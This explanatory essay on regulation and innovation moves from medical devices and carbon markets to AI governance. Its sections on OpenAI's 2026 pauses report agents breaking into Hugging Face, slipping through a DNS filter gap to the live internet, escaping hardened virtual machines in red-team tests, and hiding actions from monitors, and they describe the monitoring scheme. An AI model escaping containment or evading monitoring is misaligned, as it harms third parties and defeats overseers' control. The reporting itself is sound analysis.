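GDPR let companies launch a product without prior approval and face penalties later if it broke the rules. American law is stricter with medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts into three classes. The maker of a Class III device, such as a new kind of implant, generally needs clinical evidence and the FDA's approval before selling it. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register. In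 a survey of mostly young companies, getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring out a new kind of high-risk medical device waited 34% longer for approval than the companies that followed it. The extra 7.2 months added at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. These figures imply waits of about 21 months for followers (7.2 ÷ 0.34) and 28 for the pioneer. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the first companies had an advantage. Ariel Stern's explanation, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is that drugs are fairly similar to one another and regulators have decades of experience with them.

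Approval became faster once the FDA had published guidelines on what an application should contain, while the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. Pioneers were therefore losing time largely because the FDA had not yet written down what it wanted, which is easier to fix than a lack of scientific knowledge.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower regulatory class. He compared them with similar types that stayed in their class, and the two groups had followed the same trends before the change. Companies had trouble predicting which devices the FDA would move and when, which makes it more likely that the change itself caused what followed.

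| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the main comparison |
| New companies entering | Up 600% in FDA submissions, from a base of one per device type every ten years | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Patients' safety | No consistent change; possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

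After types of medical device moved from Class III to the less regulated Class II, companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more devices, while the most experienced companies submitted about 50% more. Heavy regulation had evidently protected companies that knew how to deal with it.

Parker Rogers attributes much of the surprising improvement in safety to lawsuits. If an injured patient sued, a manufacturer could argue in its defence that it had met the Class II requirements, but it lost that defence when its device moved to Class I. Large manufacturers then became much more likely to patent safety improvements. Small ones responded less, possibly because a company that a smaller award of damages would already bankrupt has less to fear from a huge one. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had already lost this legal protection, Rogers found no gain in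 safety, which fits his explanation.

However, the FDA chose the devices it moved partly because experience had shown them to be relatively safe. Rogers limits his conclusions to established technologies and finds that moving a device early can raise risks while people are still discovering how it fails. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules for devices and estimated that the US required about the right amount of testing before sale, while the EU would have gained from requiring more. Testing delays new products and raises their cost, but it also helps doctors and patients learn which ones work.

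A medical device's patent term starts when the inventor files for it, so every month of regulatory assessment after that leaves the company less time to sell the device under patent protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reviews a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at the EU by about 13%. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and until 2026 most evidence that the EU's newer device rules reduce innovation came from what manufacturers told researchers. Still, the model suggests that governments can keep a strict test and compensate companies for the time it takes.

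### Rules that changed what companies invented

In 1995 the business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, sometimes enough to cover the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. In its weak version, regulation leads to more invention of the kind the rule rewards. In its strong version, regulation also leaves companies more profitable than they would have been without the rule. Many economists doubt the strong version, because a company should not need a regulator to point it to a profitable invention. Porter answered that managers overlook such opportunities until something forces them to look.

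The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, is a good test of the weak version. The system caps total carbon emissions from the power stations and factories it covers, and their owners must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Owners can trade permits, so a company saves money by finding a cheap way to cut emissions, whichever technology it uses. Coverage depends partly on a plant's size, so *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) could compare similar companies inside and outside the system.

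"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change" found that the European Union's Emissions Trading System increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it covered. These companies did not patent less in other fields, so they had not just moved inventors from other work. Companies outside the system did not change what they patented.

The effect across Europe was small, an increase of nearly 1% in low-carbon patents. This implies that the covered companies previously produced only about a tenth of such patents (1% ÷ 10%), so a rule that works well on the companies it covers may still not reach most inventors. The result supports the weak Porter hypothesis but doesn't settle the strong one, because more patents don't necessarily mean more profit. It also doesn't show how much the inventions reduced emissions.

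Other rules have unintentionally changed the direction of innovation. Some French labour laws apply only once a firm has 50 employees. When demand rose, firms just below that threshold patented less overall but more in automation. Laws meant to protect workers thus gave some companies a reason to automate their jobs.

The direction of innovation can also improve while the amount falls. About half of new apps asked for at least one kind of sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, before GDPR, compared with 44% afterwards. Part of the fall continued an older trend, but legislators wanted this change, and counting lost apps does not measure it.

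### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of these studies average over thousands of companies, many of them small, whereas the most capable AI models come from a few very large ones. Rogers found the strongest effects among young or inexperienced companies, as did Jia and colleagues, so their averages probably exaggerate what similar rules would do to OpenAI or Google.

Fixed costs show the difference in size most clearly. Suppose that complying with an AI law costs any developer $10 million a year. For a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue line, that is 2% of revenue. For Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue works out at about $67 billion a year, it is far less:

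$10 million ÷ $67 billion = 0.015%

A cost like this would not slow Anthropic noticeably, though it could discourage a new competitor. A developer is also unlikely to stop growing at $499 million to avoid it, as some French firms apparently do at 49 employees, because the biggest rewards in AI are far above that threshold. But a cost that grows with the business, such as a testing rule that delayed every major model, would work more like the French tax on profits, which reduces innovation at large firms too.

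The evidence on regulatory uncertainty applies to AI better than the evidence on fixed costs does. Large AI developers can afford good lawyers, but they are nearly always in the position of Stern's pioneers, because their newest models have abilities that no regulator has assessed. Published guidance on what a safety report must contain should help them as it helped device makers. The EU's code of practice for AI already provides some of this guidance. But guidance goes out of date faster in AI, so a regulator would need enough staff to keep rewriting it.

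None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU makes a developer wait for official approval before selling a model. If a government introduced such a requirement, delay could be far more expensive than it is for medical devices. Assume that a device sells for 15 years, while an AI model earns its money in the year before better ones replace it. A wait of 7.2 months that did not extend this selling period would cost:

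Device: 7.2 ÷ 180 months = 4% of its selling time

AI model: 7.2 ÷ 12 months = 60% of its selling time

But if every developer had to wait equally long, their models would still appear in the same order and at the same intervals. Developers would lose much less, mainly by receiving their money later. An extra delay for whoever goes first, like the one Stern measured, would change behaviour more, because it would reward companies for letting a competitor reach a dangerous capability first. Economists count that as harm, but a government that wanted to slow capability progress might count it as a benefit, although developers could still use a model in their own research while it waited for release.

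Rogers' findings are a poor argument against testing advanced AI before release. They concern mature products whose failures doctors and engineers understood. The newest AI models are more like novel devices, for which he and others think review is more valuable. Lawsuits, which kept device makers careful, might also work less well on AI developers. A pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI model could cost more than Anthropic is worth. For a disaster on this scale, even the largest developer has as weak an incentive to be careful as a small device maker that can escape its debts through bankruptcy.

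Clear targets are the feature of regulation most likely to bring a benefit, and the hardest to reproduce for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from, and companies can measure it and put a price on it. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Narrower targets are possible, such as how long it takes skilled testers to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A developer that had to meet a rising standard on that measure would have a reason to invent better safeguards. The leading developers do much of the research on safeguards, so a rule covering only them would miss fewer of the relevant inventors than the carbon market did. But their researchers would also learn to do well on the particular test, and regulators would have to keep changing it to find out whether the safeguards themselves had improved.

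## What governance has cost and gained in AI

The first laws on the most capable AI models took effect little more than a year ago, so nobody has yet studied them as thoroughly as Rogers studied the rules for medical devices. But economists have worked out when it would be worth delaying a promising but possibly dangerous technology.

### When waiting pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually happens, and some sectors already using it cannot switch back, so the damage there is permanent. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

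Suppose that using the technology earns a sector $1 billion a year. It has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a 20% chance of causing its disaster in any given year. After t years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to:

0.8^t ÷ (1 + 0.8^t)

This gives 25% after five years and 10% after ten. A sector should use the technology in a given year if the $1 billion it earns exceeds the expected loss, which is this chance × 20% × the permanent damage.

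| Permanent damage if the sector is using the technology | Expected loss in the first year | When use becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | At once |
| $30 billion | $3 billion | After 8 years without a disaster |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | After 14 years without a disaster |

Society does best to start adoption in the sectors where a disaster would do the least lasting damage and add others as the evidence improves. In the full model, the best path is gradual, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

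More surprisingly, faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A sector deciding whether to use the technology this year compares this year's earnings with all the damage a disaster would do from then on. With a discount rate of 5% and damage that grows by 1% a year, that total is worth 25 times the first year's damage (1 ÷ 0.04). If the damage grows by 3% a year, the total is worth 50 times the first year's damage (1 ÷ 0.02). The $30 billion loss in the table would become $60 billion, and the sector should wait 11 years instead of eight.

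Companies adopt the technology too early because other people bear much of the damage. If companies bore none of it, they would start immediately in all three sectors in the table. A tax of just over $1 billion a year on each sector would stop them, even in the sector where they should start immediately. That is why Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform rule helps but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour taxing the technology and restricting its use in particular sectors.

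### What a critic would reject

The case for waiting depends on how people learn about the danger. In the basic model, they learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. But if they learn mainly by using it, they learn little by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans showed that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. He also found that penalties imposed after harm occurs, particularly liability for damage, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

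A developer can reverse the adoption of a model that runs on its own servers by withdrawing it within hours, but it can't recall one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Liability also has limits, since no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

The model also has a single society deciding how fast to adopt, with no foreign rival that might adopt faster. It counts only higher output as a benefit, although AI might also save lives. Charles Jones found in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that people who would accept little risk of extinction for higher incomes might accept much more for longer lives.

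When the model is applied to AI developers, its most doubtful assumption is that a technology improves at the same rate however widely people use it. Revenue from today's AI models pays for the next ones, so slower adoption would also slow capability progress. The model also concerns the danger from using a technology, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. For that kind of danger, the relevant delay is in training and testing, and OpenAI has tried such a delay twice.

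### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

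OpenAI had stopped some work even earlier. Immediately after the incident in July, it shut down the research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it reviewed each job before letting it resume. This may be why *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July.

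OpenAI used the pause to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and missed some training runs and tests with tools. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

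Agents that work at computer speed can do a lot in an hour. The written reasoning can also mislead. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that it doesn't always reflect what a model is aiming for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter for the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for this work "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

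OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the whole system further. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon reports that it decided on the wider halt on 25 September or shortly afterwards, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Most of the work therefore probably stopped for about six days rather than 11.

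| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hugging Face incident; Astra's hacking ability | Agent reached the internet during training |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 11 days at most |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No live internet access; AI agents test the isolation |

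OpenAI's pause in training made many other companies' software safer. Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents escaping from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine them, and finding new routes to the internet and to one another. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. During the exercise, it also found a flaw in Brotli, a tool that web software uses to compress data, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without realising it was dangerous, and had not released a new version until OpenAI told them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

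OpenAI also changed its view of what should happen before training. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for every leading developer to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a reinforcement learning run. It admits that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, although somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

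The pauses did not leave OpenAI far behind. On 18 October, 17 days after training resumed, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. OpenAI released a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to the list of posts in OpenAI's *Safety*. That month Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its main index. These models probably owed much to work done before the pauses, so their success is weak evidence of how much the pauses delayed them.

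### Counting the lost days

The simplest measure of the cost is the share of a year that OpenAI lost:

August: 14 ÷ 365 = 3.8%

September: 11 ÷ 365 = 3.0%

Together: 25 ÷ 365 = 6.8%

This estimate could be too high, because many researchers kept working, the August pause covered only one kind of training, and the wider September halt may have lasted six days. It could also be too low, because the largest run was paused for more than two weeks, other jobs stayed paused while staff moved them to safer systems, and a delay to one run can hold up everything that depends on it. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

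The permanent safeguards may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the total computing power is fixed, every 120 units now support 100 units of that activity:

20 ÷ 120 = 16.7%, or 61 days' worth in a year

The estimate applies only to the monitored work, and the overhead varies widely. OpenAI can also buy more chips. Still, a safeguard that runs every day can slow a developer more than a widely reported stoppage.

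It is also debatable how much of this cost governance caused. No statute required either pause, though the August one followed partly from OpenAI's promise in its Preparedness Framework to stop developing models with critical abilities. But a company that had made no such promise would still have had to repair systems that its agents kept escaping, so much of the cost came from having built those systems too weakly. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested were more clearly a cost of governance, though the size of that cost is unknown.

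Anthropic took OpenAI's pause in August as support for its own approach. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed a training run by at least six weeks. That is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined, although it affected only the start of one model's training and not everything under way.

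### Progress before and after the rules

The EU's new legal duties for leading AI developers began in August 2025, and California's began in January 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, which suggests that the laws have not seriously slowed these developers.

Google DeepMind reported no such change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong result to more computing power and investment in its organisation. A month later, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent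 gains. The company's progress may have begun to accelerate in the meantime, or he may have been using a looser standard.

These figures refute the prediction that publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents would halt capability progress. They don't show that the rules are harmless, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have progressed without them. If reporting duties had held Anthropic to 2.0 times its old pace when it would otherwise have reached 2.2, the rules would have slowed it by 9% (0.2 ÷ 2.2), and METR would still have found that progress had doubled. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to detect a slowdown of that size.

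Developers were buying more computing power and using better AI tools during the same period, which could hide the effect of a law. The laws required little that the companies had not already promised, so they provide only weak evidence of what stricter laws would do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind face the same rules in California and Europe, which suggests that something other than those rules explains most of the difference between them. However, the two companies use different measures, and one reported on itself.

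A better study would compare developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold with similar ones just below it, as economists did with French firms around 50 employees. But too few developers are near that threshold for the comparison to work.

### Compliance costs and late arrivals in Europe

Economists argued about the cost of AI rules before any were in force. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated that meeting the proposed AI Act's requirements could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He also calculated that a business with €10 million in yearly revenue could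 pay up to €400,000 to use one high-risk system.

Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% was for companies that had none of the required procedures already. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of the total. If a tenth of AI spending goes to such systems, the extra cost is:

0.10 × 17% = 1.7% of all AI spending

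The main dispute is therefore over the share of systems that count as high-risk. About a third of the 113 European start-ups in appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) thought their systems would, a share that would raise the figure to about 5.7%, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. These were fears about an unfinished law, and start-ups that disliked it had more reason to answer. Most companies have still not paid these costs because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties that would impose them.

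Evidence that European users had to wait for products is firmer.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy law |

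Meta also refused to license some of its Llama models that handle images to companies based in the EU. Europeans lost months of use in each case, and businesses that wanted to build on Llama had to choose another model. None of the delays came from the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which had not yet taken effect. The wording of the law didn't always determine whether a product was delayed either, since Britain had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU and Google launched Bard there at once. A company may also hold back a product partly to put pressure on regulators, so a delay doesn't always reflect what compliance requires.

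The revenue thresholds in the American laws spare small firms most of these costs. The EU has no such threshold for general-purpose models, but investors still fund European developers. The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began. But Mistral is well known and had a large industrial backer, the chip equipment maker ASML, so its fundraising is poor evidence about the start-ups that investors turned down.

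### Does oversight make people use AI?

Supporters of regulation say it can pay for itself by giving people a reason to trust AI. Survey evidence appears to support this. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and 83% said they would be more willing to trust a system with safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks.

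But people often use AI without trusting it. In the same survey, 66% used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it. Trust was also higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, where rules tend to be stronger. This makes it hard to argue that stronger regulation simply leads to more trust, though it doesn't show that regulation reduces trust, because richer countries differ in many other ways.

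An experiment can better isolate the effect of oversight. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a label from an independent auditor. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. However, the products were imaginary, and a label would presumably raise trust just as much if the audit behind it were poor, so the gain is real only if the auditor is willing to refuse the label.

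Actual adoption seems to depend more on skills, income and the kinds of business in each country than on regulation. According to Eurostat, 42% of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones. The same AI Act applies in both countries, so it can't account for the eightfold difference. This weakens both the claim that the law is to blame for slow adoption and the claim that it will speed adoption up.

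### When weak oversight ends in a stoppage

The stronger evidence of a gain from governance comes from companies that had to stop because nobody had dealt with a problem earlier. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the incident. Cruise then stopped running driverless taxis across the country. Fourteen months later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding its driverless taxis. Cruise's competitor Waymo worked under the same state rules and kept expanding. Earlier and more demanding checks might have delayed Cruise by some months, but that would probably have harmed it much less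 than losing its permits and credibility.

Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, after finding that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for its use of personal data and no way to keep out young children. OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and restored the service four weeks later. It could have made these small changes before launch.

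Estimates of the block's effect on Italian workers show how uncertain such costs can be. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days, then recovered as many of them found ways around the block. Using a larger sample in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while the output of less experienced ones briefly rose.

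In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department interrupted access for many more people. It told Anthropic to keep its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled them for every customer to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), so customers lost about two and a half weeks of access.

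That was a downside of government action, and it affected products that people were already using. But it is a poor argument against rules. No American law provided for an official review before the launch, so officials who became worried had only a crude way to intervene. An earlier review might have taken just as long, but customers would not have started to rely on models that disappeared within days.

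Outside scrutiny can also find weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. METR and Redwood Research discovered a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, Reuters reports. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their conduct after the Hugging Face incident. Some of them would otherwise not have known they had anything to investigate.

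### Arguments about speed

President Trump objects that slowing down would lose America its lead over China. In September 2026 he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI's dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. A government that fears a hostile power with better AI has good reason to care about a delay of months. But how much of its lead America loses depends on who slows down. If the lead were six months and every American developer paused for 25 days, the country would lose about 14% of it. OpenAI paused alone, and Anthropic and Google could continue, so America's lead may not have shrunk at all.

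OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it now wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or what would count as passing. To help measure progress, it has published its record on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It sensibly proposes using this alongside other tests, because later training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

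Others want to go much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning, a ban makes sense if the possible damage is permanent and enormous, and if researchers can learn what they need without building the systems. Amodei denies the second condition, at least for the weak models of 2023, and much of what OpenAI learned about containing agents came from agents that had escaped.

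*Radical Optionality* warns that governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may find that they can no longer act if they wait. It recommends that they start building the capacity to govern now, whatever they expect of AI. Hiring technical staff and obtaining access to developers' records would delay few models, and the Commerce Department might have used both in June. But a government must still decide at some point that it knows enough to use its powers, and by then companies will have more money to resist.

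In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that how fast models improve matters as much as either side thinks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. A hospital has to test a new system, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, which can take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and into society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call this resilience the most neglected defence.

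If they are right about benefits, society loses very little when a model's release is delayed by a few weeks, because most users would not have been ready for it. The difference between Danish and Romanian companies fits this view. Mathematics is an exception, since a proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it.

The argument from Kapoor and his colleagues is less reassuring about danger, because slow institutions hold back the benefits of AI more reliably than its harms. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without any hospital or ministry adopting AI first, and a person who wants help with a weapon does not need to retrain a workforce. Resilience would limit the damage from such events. Kapoor and his colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but that research happens inside a few companies that adopt new models almost immediately,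 so slow adoption elsewhere will do little to restrain it.
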